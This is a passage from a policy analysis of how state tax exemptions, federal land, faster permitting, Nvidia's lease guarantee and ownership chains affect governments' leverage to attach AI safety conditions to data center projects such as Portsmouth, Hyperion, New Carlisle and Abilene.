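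The 30% matters to a state legislature that wants jobs, but the effect of public support on the total amount of AI computing is probably much smaller.

### Why a low share can mean more leverage

An exemption gives a state the most to bargain with when it does not decide where the company builds. Suppose two companies are each considering a $10 billion campus in the same state, which offers an exemption worth $320 million. The amounts below are what each option is worth to the company after all costs, in millions of dollars:

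| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| This state, without the exemption | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Best site in another state | 500 | 1,200 |
| This state, with the exemption | 1,320 | 1,320 |
| What it does without the exemption | Builds here anyway | Builds in the other state |
| Most a condition can cost before it refuses | 320 | 120 |

The exemption is wasted on Company A in the usual sense, because A would have come without it. But if A lost the exemption, its best option would be to stay and pay the tax, so it would accept a condition that cost it up to the full $320 million. Company B comes only because of the exemption and has a good site elsewhere, so it would leave if the condition cost more than $120 million.

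If Justice and Shepherd are right, about 70% of Georgia's data center construction resembles Company A's, which would give the state more leverage than the 90% estimate implies. But a state cannot easily tell the two companies apart, since both have an incentive to act like B. A condition costing $200 million would bind A but drive B away, so a legislature afraid of losing the 30% will probably ask for much less than most companies would accept.

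### What has happened where support shrank

The best test of these estimates would be to remove an exemption and see which companies leave. Several states moved toward doing this in 2026, but none has yet provided a clean test.

Reports conflict over the repeal of Pennsylvania's tax exemption for data centers. Corbley (2026) reported in *Tax Breaks for Data Centers Are Ending, With More States Revoking Them* that the legislature passed a repeal in late June. According to a later report, Direct Message News' *Pennsylvania is on track to forgo close to $2 billion by 2031* (2026), both chambers passed repeal language that month, but it never reached the governor's desk. Amazon was already claiming the exemption, which by this account was still in force in September, so companies have had no repeal to react to.

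Ohio stopped taking new applicants for its data center tax exemption but left existing agreements in place. Some lawmakers want to go further by repealing the exemption and renegotiating the long-term deals, according to *数据中心“免税红利”生变！* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. Amazon responded by pointing to the nearly $40 billion it has invested in the state since 2015. Hindustan Times noted that Meta was still building in Middleton Township in September, but this is weak evidence about the pause's effect, because a company rarely abandons a half-built data center over a change that applies only to new applicants.

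Virginia kept its tax exemption for data centers in 2026 and turned to taxing the electricity they use. Since August 2025, Florida has limited its exemption to data centers with at least 100 megawatts of computing equipment, which excludes small operators but still covers the kind of data center that frontier developers use.

Washington State has gone furthest in ending tax breaks for data centers. Lawmakers have already ended the exemption for replacement servers, and the governor now wants to end the remaining one for new data centers. Robinson reported that the proposal will be part of the governor's 2027–29 budget plan and needs the legislature's approval.

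Washington State officials once decided that data centers did not qualify for a tax deferral meant for rural manufacturers. Yahoo and Microsoft then stopped building expansions in the center of the state, and Yahoo warned lawmakers that it might move its data centers to Oregon, which has no sales tax. Raw Story's *How a tax break for data centers snowballed* reports that a Microsoft lobbyist called Washington "no longer competitive" for the industry. In 2010, lawmakers created a sales tax exemption for rural data centers.

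This is some of the strongest evidence that taxes matter, because the companies stopped building instead of merely complaining. But a pause is also a good bargaining tactic because it costs much less than moving, and lawmakers gave in before anyone could find out whether Yahoo would have left. Washington JLARC's *Data Center Equipment* (2016) recommended keeping the exemption, and the commission overseeing the state's auditors cited competition from other regions as a reason to keep checking whether it was worth the cost.

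Reactions to this year's changes will take longer to appear. Virginia's JLARC found that a single data center building takes 12 to 18 months to construct and a full campus can take five years or more. Companies planned most of their current projects under the old rules. A drop in new projects in Ohio would probably not show up in construction figures before 2027 or 2028, and by then local opposition and electricity shortages might explain it just as well.

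### Microsoft's decision on local tax breaks

In January 2026, Microsoft said it would stop asking local governments to reduce its property taxes. A company that voluntarily gives up a tax break cannot have needed it very much, so this is a rare direct sign that these breaks have a low but-for share, meaning that few decisions about where to build depend on them, at least for Microsoft.

Figures from Georgia suggest why the decision was affordable. Justice and Shepherd combined data on four large projects around Atlanta into one representative complex worth $2.28 billion. It would owe $33.6 million a year in property tax, and the average local tax break would reduce that by 17.3%, or $5.8 million. Georgia's 4% state sales tax on the complex's $1.81 billion of equipment would be about $72 million, more than 12 years' worth of the local tax break.

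Microsoft can still use the state exemptions, which are worth far more to it. ProPublica found that companies had saved more than $474 million through Washington's exemption since 2018. Over 65% of this, or more than $300 million, went to Microsoft, and Washington has a modest number of data centers.

Microsoft may also have gained from giving up the tax break. Local opposition can delay or stop a project, and a county is more likely to welcome a data center that pays its full property tax. If an extra few million dollars a year in tax gets a campus approved several months sooner, the money is well spent. It is too early to say whether the decision has changed where Microsoft builds.

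### Whether a state gains power once the data center is built

The balance of power may shift toward the government once the company has chosen a site and built on it. The economist Raymond Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain in *Sovereignty at Bay*, his 1971 book about multinational companies. The standard example is a mine in a developing country. Before the company digs, it can go elsewhere, so the government offers low taxes to attract it. Once the company has invested in the mine, it cannot take the mine away, and the government can raise taxes or demand new terms.

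A company has less leverage after it builds a data center. It can no longer put the full investment somewhere else, and leaving would mean abandoning whatever it cannot move or sell.

Data centers fit this theory less well than mines, because so much of their value is in equipment that soon wears out or becomes outdated. In Georgia's representative complex, the land and buildings are worth $478 million and the equipment $1.81 billion. A company replaces its servers every few years and can install the new ones in another state, so each replacement partly restores its threat to leave.

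If a state ended its tax break, most data center owners would find it cheaper to pay the tax than to move. If Georgia ended its exemption and the owner of the complex replaced all its equipment at the original price, the owner would owe about $72 million in state sales tax, plus local tax. To avoid this, the owner would have to give up buildings worth $452 million and their electricity supply, then find another site with enough power. The owner could sell the buildings but would still lose months of computing during the move.

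A company can more credibly threaten to build its next campus in another state than to move an existing one. It can keep its current buildings full and put all its growth elsewhere, so a state that wants more construction has to take the threat seriously.

Washington's sequence of cuts follows Vernon's theory closely. Lawmakers first ended the exemption for replacement servers, a change that affects companies with data centers already in the state. They kept the exemption for new data centers, which could still attract other companies. The proposed second cut would raise about $25 million a year, less than half of what the governor's office expects from the first. Virginia's tax on electricity also applies to data centers that are already running, but leaves the exemption the state promised them in place.

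Ohio's pause, by contrast, withdraws the offer of a tax break from companies that have not built yet and can easily go elsewhere, while companies that have already sunk money into data centers there keep theirs. This is probably because the existing recipients have agreements with the state.

Companies know that a government can weaken its promises after they build, so they try to get long commitments in advance. Industry representatives told Justice and Shepherd that the expiration date is one of the most important features of an exemption. Justice and Shepherd cite a 2022 count in which 26 states had incentives lasting at least ten years, including 11 whose incentives had no expiration date.

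Virginia has gone especially far in limiting its own ability to change its tax exemption. The exemption it adopted in 2010 covered purchases through 2020, and in 2016 the legislature moved the end date to 2035. In 2023 it offered a further extension to 2040 for any company that invests at least $35 billion and creates 1,000 jobs, and to 2050 for one that invests $100 billion and creates 2,500. By late 2024, the extension applied only to Amazon, which had agreed to invest $35 billion in new Virginia locations by 2040. JLARC warned that taking the extension away could lead to legal challenges. Virginia's best opportunity to seek new conditions from Amazon was before it signed that agreement. The state has already promised not to tax the replacement servers Amazon will keep buying while the exemption lasts.

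## Federal land, permits and power: what faster construction is worth

A tax exemption saves a company a few percent of what it spends on a data center. A government can also help the company open the data center sooner, which a developer short of computing capacity may value more. The US federal government can do this by leasing its land, speeding up its environmental reviews and helping to get power plants and transmission lines built.

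### What a federal site offers

A large data center on private land usually needs zoning approval from a local government, which can take years. Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) describes zoning as one of the most common reasons that energy projects fail. A project on Energy or Defense Department land avoids zoning but needs a review under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in which a federal agency studies the environmental effects of a major decision before making it. NEPA reviews can also take years, but the federal government controls their pace, while it has little influence over a county zoning board. Anthropic needs data centers and was lobbying for this policy, so its account probably favors federal land.

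A former industrial site may also have a good connection to the grid. The Energy Department's site near Portsmouth, Ohio, used a great deal of electricity to enrich uranium during the Cold War. According to *Route 23, Ohio*, from the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), SB Energy, the SoftBank company developing the site, told investors that the local transmission lines have spare capacity partly because the old plant closed. But old nuclear sites need cleaning up before anyone can build on them.

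### The 2025 order on data center permits

In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). It covers AI data centers that need more than 100 megawatts, along with the power plants, transmission lines and chips they depend on. A project qualifies if its sponsor commits at least $500 million, it adds more than 100 megawatts of demand, it protects national security, or one of four cabinet secretaries designates it. Any data center built to train frontier models would easily meet the spending and power thresholds.

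The order requires the Commerce Department to start a program to support these projects financially, possibly through loans, loan guarantees, grants and tax incentives. The Interior and Energy departments must offer sites on their land, and the Defense Department must look for suitable sites on military bases.

Agencies also have to shorten environmental reviews. They can do this with categorical exclusions, which exempt types of action that normally do little environmental harm from case-by-case study. The order also limits when federal money triggers a NEPA review. If the aid covers less than half of a project's cost, agencies presume that the government does not control the project and that the aid needs no review. But an agency that attached detailed requirements to a loan might find it harder to argue that it lacks control, and a lawsuit over the missing review could delay the project.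 The risk is probably small for a requirement to test AI models, because it has little to do with how a borrower spends a construction loan.

The order revoked a January 2025 order that had tied the use of federal sites to model testing, and none of the new order's criteria concern a developer's models. But agencies still have discretion. They consult the Commerce Department about which companies should get sites, and no company can go to court to enforce the order. An agency can therefore ask a company for concessions before signing a lease.

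Projects can also enter FAST-41, a federal program in which the agencies reviewing a project coordinate their timetables and publish them on a public dashboard. The program doesn't remove any reviews, as Data Center Frontier's *Build Fast, Pay Your Way* (2026) explains. The first data center it covered, in April 2026, was a building on a commercial campus in Virginia owned by the data center company QTS. Companies can therefore get this help without using federal land, which makes private sites more attractive and reduces what the government can ask for in return for a federal site.

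### The approvals that remain

The order speeds up only federal decisions. A utility still has to approve the connection to the grid, which Anthropic estimates takes four to six years for a new power plant. State regulators approve most transmission lines, and lines completed since 2005 have taken more than ten years on average. A line that crosses only federal land does not need state approval, but few sites are close enough to a power source to use such a line. State agencies also issue most air pollution permits, under federal law.

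A company generally needs all these approvals except the grid connection before it can start construction. Getting zoning approval a year sooner therefore doesn't let it start any earlier if it is still waiting for its air permit.

### How far the Energy Department's sites have got

In April 2025, the Energy Department identified 16 of its sites where companies could build AI data centers. It first selected Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. Portsmouth was on the list of 16, according to AP's *Trump Officials Announce 10-Gigawatt Data Center, Gas Plans* (2026), but was not one of the first four selected.

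| Site | Most advanced step reported | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth | Energy Department is leasing land to an SB Energy affiliate; OpenAI has leased the planned data centers | Lease |
| Savannah River | Department chose the contractor Amentum in July 2026 to negotiate a lease | Negotiation |
| Paducah | NextEra Energy and Brookfield announced early plans in July 2026 | Announcement |
| Idaho and Oak Ridge | Department selected the sites and planned to invite developers | Invitation |
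| The other 11 | Department identified them as possible sites | Identification |

At Savannah River, Amentum proposes a one-gigawatt data center with about two gigawatts of its own generation, first from natural gas and later from nuclear power. NNSA, the part of the Energy Department that oversees nuclear weapons, said that choosing Amentum for negotiations did not award it a lease (NNSA 2026). NextEra and Brookfield's proposals for Paducah are even less advanced, and Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* describes them as "early stage plans".

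The government can still set conditions at Savannah River, where Amentum has no lease yet. It has largely lost that opportunity at Portsmouth, at least for the land already leased.

### The Portsmouth project

The Energy and Commerce departments announced the Portsmouth project in March 2026. SB Energy and SoftBank plan to build 10 gigawatts of power generation, at least 9.2 gigawatts of it from natural gas, to run a data center campus. A fact sheet from the Department of Energy (2026) lists what SB Energy promised:

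- to pay for faster cleanup of the old uranium plant
- to pay for $4.2 billion of transmission lines and substations that it is building with the utility AEP Ohio
- to pay for new power capacity whether or not it uses it
- to cut its electricity use or supply backup power in emergencies
- to give $40 million to the surrounding communities

Japan would provide $33.3 billion for the gas plants under its 2025 trade agreement with the United States. Cape Fear Advisors reports that a SoftBank affiliate would operate the plants for a company jointly owned by the Commerce Department and part of the Japan Bank for International Cooperation, a state-owned lender. But SB Energy's filings describe the funding as less certain than the fact sheet does, and the company told investors that it had signed no agreement with any government body about funding, building, owning or operating the plants.

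OpenAI became the tenant in August 2026. According to an announcement by Nvidia (2026), OpenAI will lease the campus for 20 years and use 8 gigawatts of computing equipment. It also added $40 million to the community fund. The first 800 megawatts should open in 2028 and the last phases in 2032.

Most of this campus will not be on federal land. The first phase of the federal lease covers 189 acres, while Pike County, where the site is located, describes a project of several thousand acres. In its registration statement, SB Energy said it expects a substantial majority of the campus's 17 buildings to stand on private land nearby (Salley, 2026, *Beyond the PORTS Fence*). By late May, a company had applied for a state permit to build there (Forster, 2026, *A company's plan for a massive data center complex in Pike County*). If the Energy Department had demanded too much for its 189 acres, SB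 Energy might have been able to put the buildings planned for them on private land too. The land alone therefore probably gave the department little leverage.

### Nvidia's guarantee

OpenAI is growing too fast, and its credit record is too weak, to finance a project of this size on its own promise to pay rent. Nvidia therefore guaranteed part of OpenAI's obligations for the first 4.25 gigawatts, up to $105 billion. Nvidia had considered guaranteeing about $250 billion, according to Fortune (2026). SB Energy's affiliate agreed to sign the lease only if Nvidia signed the guarantee, according to the form of the contract in a quarterly filing by Nvidia (2026).

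The guarantee applies if OpenAI becomes insolvent or stops paying, and the landlord intends to end the lease. Nvidia can then take over the lease, have the landlord find another tenant or a buyer, let the lease end, or delay the decision for up to a year while covering certain costs. If the landlord recovers less than a guaranteed minimum value, Nvidia pays the difference. For example, if the minimum value of a building were $10 billion and a new tenant's lease were worth $7 billion, Nvidia would owe $3 billion.

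OpenAI has promised to repay Nvidia anything it spends this way. State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026) points out that OpenAI would owe this money only after failing to pay its rent, so Nvidia could not count on getting it.

As with a government loan, the face value overstates the benefit. OpenAI gets a campus that lenders would otherwise have refused to finance, or financed only at a higher interest rate. Each percentage point saved on $105 billion of debt would be worth about $1 billion a year.

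### What each backer asked for

Nvidia and the Energy Department attached terms to their support. Pike County has so far only proposed its terms, which it published for public comment in November. At the end of that month, the local radio station WKKJ reported that negotiations were continuing (*Public Benefits Being Negotiated from Piketon-Area Massive Data Center Development*, 2026).

| Backer | What it offers | What it asks for |
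|---|---|---|
| Energy Department | Lease of federal land | Payment for cleanup |
| Pike County | No property tax on each building for 15 years | $1.5 billion in other payments, if SB Energy builds all 17 buildings |
| Nvidia | Guarantee of up to $105 billion | Only Nvidia's computing equipment at the site, with limited exceptions |

Nothing in the Energy Department's list of commitments concerns how OpenAI trains, tests or protects its models. A lease can contain terms that a fact sheet leaves out, but the department publicized even the $40 million community fund, so it would probably have publicized a safety condition too.

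The draft term sheet from Pike County (2026) contains a useful way to reach the developer. It defines "the Company" to include SB Energy's tenants and names OpenAI as the expected tenant. A final agreement with that definition could put obligations on OpenAI directly, if OpenAI signed it or SB Energy passed them on in its lease. The county is using the agreement to ask for money for schools, townships and mental health services, which is what a county government needs.

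Only Nvidia secured a condition on the technology OpenAI uses at the campus. This shows that a backer can get such a condition when the project depends on its support. But Nvidia asked for a small concession. OpenAI already buys large numbers of Nvidia chips, so by agreeing to exclusivity it mainly gives up the chance to use competition between suppliers to get better terms. It might have resisted a condition that could delay the release of a model.

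The federal government could have tried to provide the guarantee itself, since Executive Order 14318 lists loan guarantees among the possible forms of support. It would have been competing with Nvidia, which expects to earn $150 billion to $200 billion from each generation of equipment at the site. With that much to gain, Nvidia can offer terms that a government wanting safety conditions could not match. But Nvidia reduced the guarantee after investors worried about the risk, and it has only an option to support the remaining 3.8 gigawatts. If it declines, OpenAI and SB Energy may need another guarantor for nearly half the campus.

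Nvidia's guarantee also ends once OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating. A government guarantee with similar terms would give the government no leverage over OpenAI after that, unless the contract kept the safety condition in force longer.

### What six months are worth

To compare faster construction with a tax exemption, it helps to put both in dollars. The value of opening early is roughly:

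value = gigawatts × years gained × (revenue − cost of computing)

A rough estimate can combine Nvidia's equipment figures with Anthropic's accounts. Revenue and computing costs are both for one gigawatt over one year.

*Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee*, by Rooprai and Bautzer, reports that Nvidia expects to earn $600 billion by selling OpenAI 16 gigawatts of computing equipment. That is $37.5 billion per gigawatt, or about $9.4 billion a year if the equipment lasts five years and capital costs 8% a year. The cap on Nvidia's guarantee, about $25 billion per gigawatt, can serve as an estimate of the cost of the building and its power supply. Spread over 20 years at the same rate, that adds $2.5 billion a year. This estimate is probably too low, because the guarantee covers only part of the lease and power payments. In total, a gigawatt of computing costs about $12 billion a year.

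In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $2.07 of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute. At that ratio, a gigawatt would bring in about $25 billion a year and leave $13 billion after compute costs.

Suppose a campus has $30 billion of equipment and is in a state with a 6% sales tax. At Nvidia's prices, $30 billion buys enough equipment for 0.8 gigawatts, the same size as the first phase at Portsmouth.

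| | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Revenue from opening six months early | 10.0 |
| Cost of the computing for those six months | −4.8 |
| Value of the head start | 5.2 |
| Value of the sales tax exemption | 1.8 |

Finishing construction six months sooner would be worth almost three times as much as the exemption, which is worth about two months. Federal income tax would reduce both amounts by the same proportion, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

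The $5.2 billion is uncertain because Anthropic has to pay staff and other costs from what is left after compute, and a new data center may earn less than its existing ones. But the head start would be worth less than the exemption only if the developer kept less than $4.5 billion per gigawatt a year after compute costs, about a third of the estimated amount. Anthropic may also pay less for a gigawatt than these figures assume, because it uses chips from Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia. If a gigawatt cost it $9 billion a year, the same method would value the head start at $3.9 billion.

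The result depends more on whether a delay makes the developer lose profit or only postpones it. If the campus would earn the same profit for five years whenever it opened, opening six months late would push that profit back by half a year. Discounted at 8% a year, that costs only about $1.6 billion, slightly less than the exemption. The higher figure applies if the developer loses that profit for good, perhaps because customers sign up with a competitor or because computing becomes less scarce and profits fall. Anthropic doesn't have enough compute to meet demand, so for now it probably loses sales when a campus is delayed, though that could change quickly if the industry builds too much.

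Most of this value goes to the developer. A landlord gains only some extra months of rent, though it has other reasons to build quickly. For example, OpenAI can terminate its leases at Portsmouth if SB Energy misses certain milestones.

If no one else could offer this developer a six-month head start, the government could attach a condition costing the developer up to $5.2 billion. Almost any safety test would cost less, unless it delayed the release of an important model. If a private site would open only two months after the federal one, that limit falls to about $1.7 billion. If both sites would open at the same time, faster construction gives the government no leverage.

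### Whether federal sites are faster

The Department of Energy says in *Partnership Ensures Affordable Energy, Powers AI Future at Portsmouth Site* (2026) that leasing land at Portsmouth "helps fast-track development". The strongest support for this claim is that officials and SB Energy broke ground there in March 2026, 11 months after the department listed the site. That is quick compared with zoning processes that can last years.

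But the groundbreaking ceremony does not show that construction had started. Cape Fear Advisors described satellite images from late October and early November that showed cleared land near the first two buildings but no foundations. If the first phase opens in 2028, that will be 21 to 33 months after the ceremony. Anthropic expects a frontier data center to take 18 to 24 months to build anywhere, so a private project that already had its permits could probably match that schedule.

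The department's broader program is running late. It wanted data centers operating on selected sites by the end of 2027, but even if Amentum had signed a lease at Savannah River and started building on the day the department selected it, 18 months of construction would have run until January 2028.

Portsmouth's mix of land is also evidence against a large federal advantage. If building on federal land saved many months, SB Energy would have a strong reason to put as many buildings there as possible, yet it expects to put most of them on private land. There may not have been enough clean federal land available, but at least in Pike County, building on private land does not seem slow enough to deter the company. People familiar with the project told Rooprai and Bautzer that local opposition was unlikely to delay it, partly because the state supports it.

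Electricity is a bigger constraint than land. Private developers increasingly build their own gas plants to avoid waiting for a grid connection, and the federal projects at Portsmouth and Savannah River do the same. Anthropic notes that some on-site generation can let a data center open early at partial capacity. The wait for a grid connection makes a former nuclear site with a good connection attractive, but a private campus with its own gas plant can avoid much of that wait too.

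Federal land does not exempt the gas plants at Portsmouth from the steps a private project would face. Ohio's siting board had scheduled hearings for December and January on a 1.77-gigawatt plant. A second plant, of 5 gigawatts, had no full application by mid-November, and nobody had applied to build the gas pipeline. AEP Ohio's new transmission line was further along, but still depended on a study by PJM, the regional grid operator. Turbine supply is another risk. SoftBank took a $3.7 billion charge in November to give up some reservations for power equipment, although SB Energy maintains it can still get turbines in time.

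Private projects also face delays, including a smaller one 25 miles away. SOAR AI leased part of a former paper mill in Chillicothe in August 2026, with 25 megawatts of power to start and 62 megawatts due by August 2027. By late November the landlord had not handed over the building, although reusing an existing one should have been quick. The project could still be running at least a year before Portsmouth, but it is less than a hundredth of the size, so its schedule is weak evidence of how long a private campus of several gigawatts would take.

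On this evidence, a federal site may save some time on zoning, but there is no good reason to assume it saves six months over the best private site. The federal government would have a stronger position as an owner of power plants than as a landlord. If Japan's money arrives and the Commerce Department becomes part owner of the gas plants at Portsmouth, the department will help control the electricity for a campus where OpenAI has 20-year leases. OpenAI could replace 189 acres much more easily than 9.2 gigawatts of power. The department could seek conditions in the power supply contract, but it would need to do so before the plants' owners commit to selling the power.

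## Who receives the support: cloud companies, landlords and utilities

At Portsmouth, the Energy Department is leasing land to an affiliate of SB Energy, but OpenAI will use the campus. The company that signs with the government is the legal recipient of public support, but the benefit may go to a different company or to several. A condition about AI models has to bind the developer, so a government needs to know how much of its support reaches the developer.

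### How a saving reaches the developer

Suppose a landlord rents a data center to a developer for $100 million a year, and the county cuts the landlord's property tax by $10 million. If other landlords get the same cut and have empty buildings, they will compete for the developer by lowering their rents, and most of the $10 million will go to the developer. If every building with enough electricity already has a tenant, the landlord can leave the rent at $100 million and keep the $10 million.

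Economists describe this split with two elasticities. Let *e*ₛ be the percentage by which landlords expand the supply of space when rents rise by 1%, and *e*d the percentage by which tenants cut their demand. Then:

tenant's share of the saving = *e*ₛ / (*e*ₛ + *e*d)

If a rise in rent leads landlords to add 4.5% more space and tenants to want 1.5% less, tenants get 75% of the saving from a tax cut. If a shortage of power lets landlords add only 0.5%, tenants get 25%. These numbers are illustrative, but the market in 2026 looks more like the second case. A landlord with many potential customers has little reason to share a tax cut. Crusoe, which builds and runs AI data centers, planned an expansion in Abilene, Texas, for OpenAI and Oracle, but it went to Microsoft after reported interest from Nvidia and Meta, according to Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* (2026).

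The lease can also pass the saving directly to the tenant. Under a triple-net lease, the tenant pays the property tax, insurance and maintenance as well as rent (S&P Global Ratings, *Triple-Net Lease ABS*, 2024). A tax cut then lowers the tenant's bill even if the landlord signed the agreement with the county. Oracle has four such leases for a 974-megawatt campus in Michigan, according to the credit rating agency KBRA (2026). But a landlord that expects a tax cut before signing the lease can ask for a higher rent, because the tenant cares about the total it pays. The tenant keeps the saving if the tax cut comes unexpectedly after the lease is signed.

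While the rent is still negotiable, leverage depends little on which company would keep the saving. Suppose the landlord would keep all $10 million, but the county grants the tax cut only if the tenant tests its models in a way that costs $6 million a year. The tenant would then pay $94 million in rent instead of $100 million, and the landlord would accept because it gives up $6 million to gain $10 million. Together, the two companies would accept a condition costing up to $10 million. If they had already signed a 15-year lease at $100 million, the landlord would get the benefit and the tenant would bear the cost, so the tenant would refuse unless the landlord agreed to renegotiate the lease.

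A utility has less freedom than a landlord to keep a saving, because state regulators usually set its prices to cover its costs plus a permitted profit. Cheaper borrowing therefore eventually lowers prices for all the utility's customers. Southern Company's utilities save $300 million a year on their federal loans. If regulators divided that saving among customers by electricity use, a data center that used 5% of the electricity would get about $15 million a year. It might get nothing if it had its own fixed-price power contract.

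### Hyperion: Meta's data center, in a joint venture's name

Meta will use all of Hyperion, a campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, that houses the company's largest cluster of computers for training AI. Until October 2025, the chain was roughly the simplest kind, in which one company receives the support, owns the data center and develops the models.

Laidley LLC, which Meta then owned, negotiated with local officials. The Northwest Louisiana Finance Authority's *Economic Development Financing Term Sheet* (2024), a draft of the property tax deal, offered Laidley 30 years of reduced tax if it invested at least $5 billion and created 300 jobs paying an average of 150% of the state's average wage. Laidley would pay nothing on movable property such as servers and 40% of the normal tax on buildings, or 20% if it invested $10 billion and created 500 jobs. The draft also required Laidley to repair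 any roads that construction traffic damaged, but it contained no terms about AI.

The deal did contain a graded penalty. If Laidley invested $10 billion but employed only 450 people for two years in a row, its tax rate would rise from 20% to 23.6% on buildings and from zero to 18% on movable property. If it missed the target by more than half, it would owe the full tax. A government could set graded penalties for missed safety tests in the same way, instead of choosing between canceling the whole deal and doing nothing.

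The state's help is probably worth more than the parish's. Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Selects Northeast Louisiana as Site* describes a rebate of state and local sales tax on equipment that a data center buys or leases. *Meta's $10 billion Louisiana data center is getting $3.3 billion* (Angelo, 2026) cites a Sherwood News estimate of about $3.3 billion, calculated by multiplying about $35 billion of AI chips by the combined tax rate of 9.56%.

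In October 2025, Meta transferred the campus to a joint venture. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%, according to Meta (2025). The venture owns Laidley, the company that negotiated the tax deal in Meta's place. Laidley owns the campus and leases it to Pelican Leap, a Meta subsidiary. The Alliance for Affordable Energy's *Louisiana Data Centers* (2026) traces this structure from credit rating documents.

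Meta still gets most of the benefit. It is the only tenant, and it has promised to compensate the joint venture, up to a limit, if Meta leaves within 16 years and the campus has lost value. The joint venture's $27 billion budget covers buildings, power, cooling and network connections but not servers, which suggests that Meta buys the chips itself. If so, a Meta company would presumably claim the sales tax rebate, although Angelo names Laidley as the recipient.

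The change of ownership could weaken a safety condition. Suppose the parish had required Laidley "and its affiliates" to have their models tested. When Meta owned Laidley, this requirement would have covered Meta's AI lab. But contracts often define an affiliate as a company under common control, and Meta now owns only a fifth of the joint venture. According to the Alliance for Affordable Energy, Meta also has to limit its role in the venture's decisions to keep the debt off its own balance sheet. Meta could therefore argue that the condition no longer applied to it.

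Louisiana's utility regulator has already faced a version of this problem. In August 2025, it approved three gas plants that the utility Entergy would build to supply Hyperion, on the understanding that Meta was Laidley's parent and would guarantee its obligations. Miller (2026), in *Motion for Investigation of the New Financial Arrangement of Meta Platforms, LLC*, points out that Blue Owl's investment company registered in Delaware on the day of the vote. Laidley's original power contract runs for 15 years, but Meta has the option to leave the campus every four years. Miller, representing the Alliance and another advocacy group, asked the regulator to check whether Meta's guarantee still held, but the regulator declined to investigate. The guarantee may well have survived the sale, but outsiders can't check because the contract is confidential.

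With a change-of-control clause, which lets one party reopen or end a deal if the other gets a new owner, Louisiana could have insisted that Meta sign the agreements itself before the transfer. Meta was involved from the start. Louisiana's economic development secretary recalled that the company had made clear "from day one" that it needed a sales tax exemption or rebate.

Hyperion may also get help through its electricity prices, but this is disputed. Entergy's chief executive says in Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* that Meta is paying the full cost of its power infrastructure over a 20-year contract and that other customers will save money. The Alliance for Affordable Energy says the original agreement let Entergy recover some construction and transmission costs from those customers. If the Alliance is right, part of the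 support comes from households, through a utility that has no say over Meta's models.

### New Carlisle: Amazon's tax break and Anthropic's computing

Amazon built its campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, largely to supply Anthropic with computing. Anthropic is the customer, while Amazon deals with the government and made the public promises about investment and jobs. The Indiana Economic Development Corporation (2024) announced that Amazon planned to invest $11 billion and create at least 1,000 jobs. St. Joseph County then approved local incentives that would save Amazon about $1.9 billion, according to Inside INdiana Business' *Incentives approved for $11 billion Amazon data center project*.

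Good Jobs First estimates the total support at $8.2 billion, which Angelo breaks down into about $4 billion over 50 years and another $4 billion over 35. NetChoice, a technology industry group, objects that estimates like this add up many years of sales tax that Indiana will not collect and present the sum as a giveaway. Spreading the savings over decades does make them worth less. In equal yearly amounts, they would be worth about $2.4 billion today at a discount rate of 8%. The true figure is probably higher, since Amazon buys many of the servers early.

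Anthropic benefits from Amazon's tax saving only if Amazon charges it less for computing. Their contract is private, but some of the saving should reach Anthropic if Amazon bases its price on its costs plus a margin. If Amazon instead charges whatever scarce computing will sell for, it can keep the saving.

Indiana could ask Amazon to impose a safety condition on Anthropic, but Amazon would have to weigh its tax breaks against the business of a very large customer. In a single quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent more than twice as much on compute from all its suppliers as those decades of tax breaks are estimated to be worth. Amazon would probably give up the tax breaks before it drove away much of that business. But Anthropic is short of computing capacity and could not quickly replace a large campus, so it might accept a condition that it would refuse if spare capacity were plentiful.

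### Abilene: three contracts between the city and OpenAI

Several companies stand between local government and the developer at the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas:

| Company | Role |
|---|---|
| Lancium | Owns the campus and leases part of it to Crusoe |
| Crusoe and its investors | Build and own the data centers, and lease them to Oracle |
| Oracle | Operates the data centers and rents the computing to OpenAI |
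| OpenAI | Uses the computing |

The Texas Economic Development Council (2025) describes the links from Lancium to Oracle, and Sacra's *Unmentioned Stargate partner* adds the link to OpenAI. Crusoe formed a $15 billion joint venture with its main partners, Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure, to fund the campus, according to Crusoe's law firm, Husch Blackwell. Blue Owl also invested in Hyperion.

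Lancium worked with the city and Taylor County on the original property tax abatements. In August 2025, the city council considered separate agreements for individual buildings and removed Buildings 1 through 8 from Lancium's agreement, according to Citizen Portal's *City Council approves 14 tax abatement agreements for development projects* (2025), an automated summary of the meeting. This presumably lets each building's owner hold its own tax break. OpenAI is then three contracts away from the city: the abatement, Oracle's lease and OpenAI's agreement to rent computing.

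The local promises are about jobs and tax revenue. The Development Corporation of Abilene (2025) expected at least 50 jobs per building, or 400 across all eight buildings. It also expected the campus to pay Taylor County $18 million a year in property tax for 20 years, equal to a quarter of the county's property tax budget at the time. A county that depends on a data center for that much revenue would be reluctant to cancel the deal over a dispute about AI testing.

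Anthropic has a similar arrangement in Louisiana. The Alliance for Affordable Energy reports that the landlord Hut 8 signed a 15-year, $7 billion lease with Anthropic and the neocloud Fluidstack, and is eligible for sales tax refunds on the servers and chips. To use this support to influence Anthropic, Indiana would therefore have to go through Amazon and Louisiana through Hut 8.

### Whether support misses frontier developers

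The available data on recipients suggest that most public support in these chains does not go to OpenAI or Anthropic, but they do not show the same for Google and Meta.

Amazon received more than 83% of the benefit of Indiana's sales tax exemption in 2025, according to AutoInformed. Amazon is mainly a supplier to frontier developers, so its share is evidence that the support goes to cloud companies. In Oregon, though, Alphabet and Meta, which develop frontier models themselves, were two of the four companies that shared the $616 million in property tax abatements. Good Jobs First found that almost every data center project around Columbus, Ohio, received a full property tax abatement, including projects by Amazon, Google and Meta.

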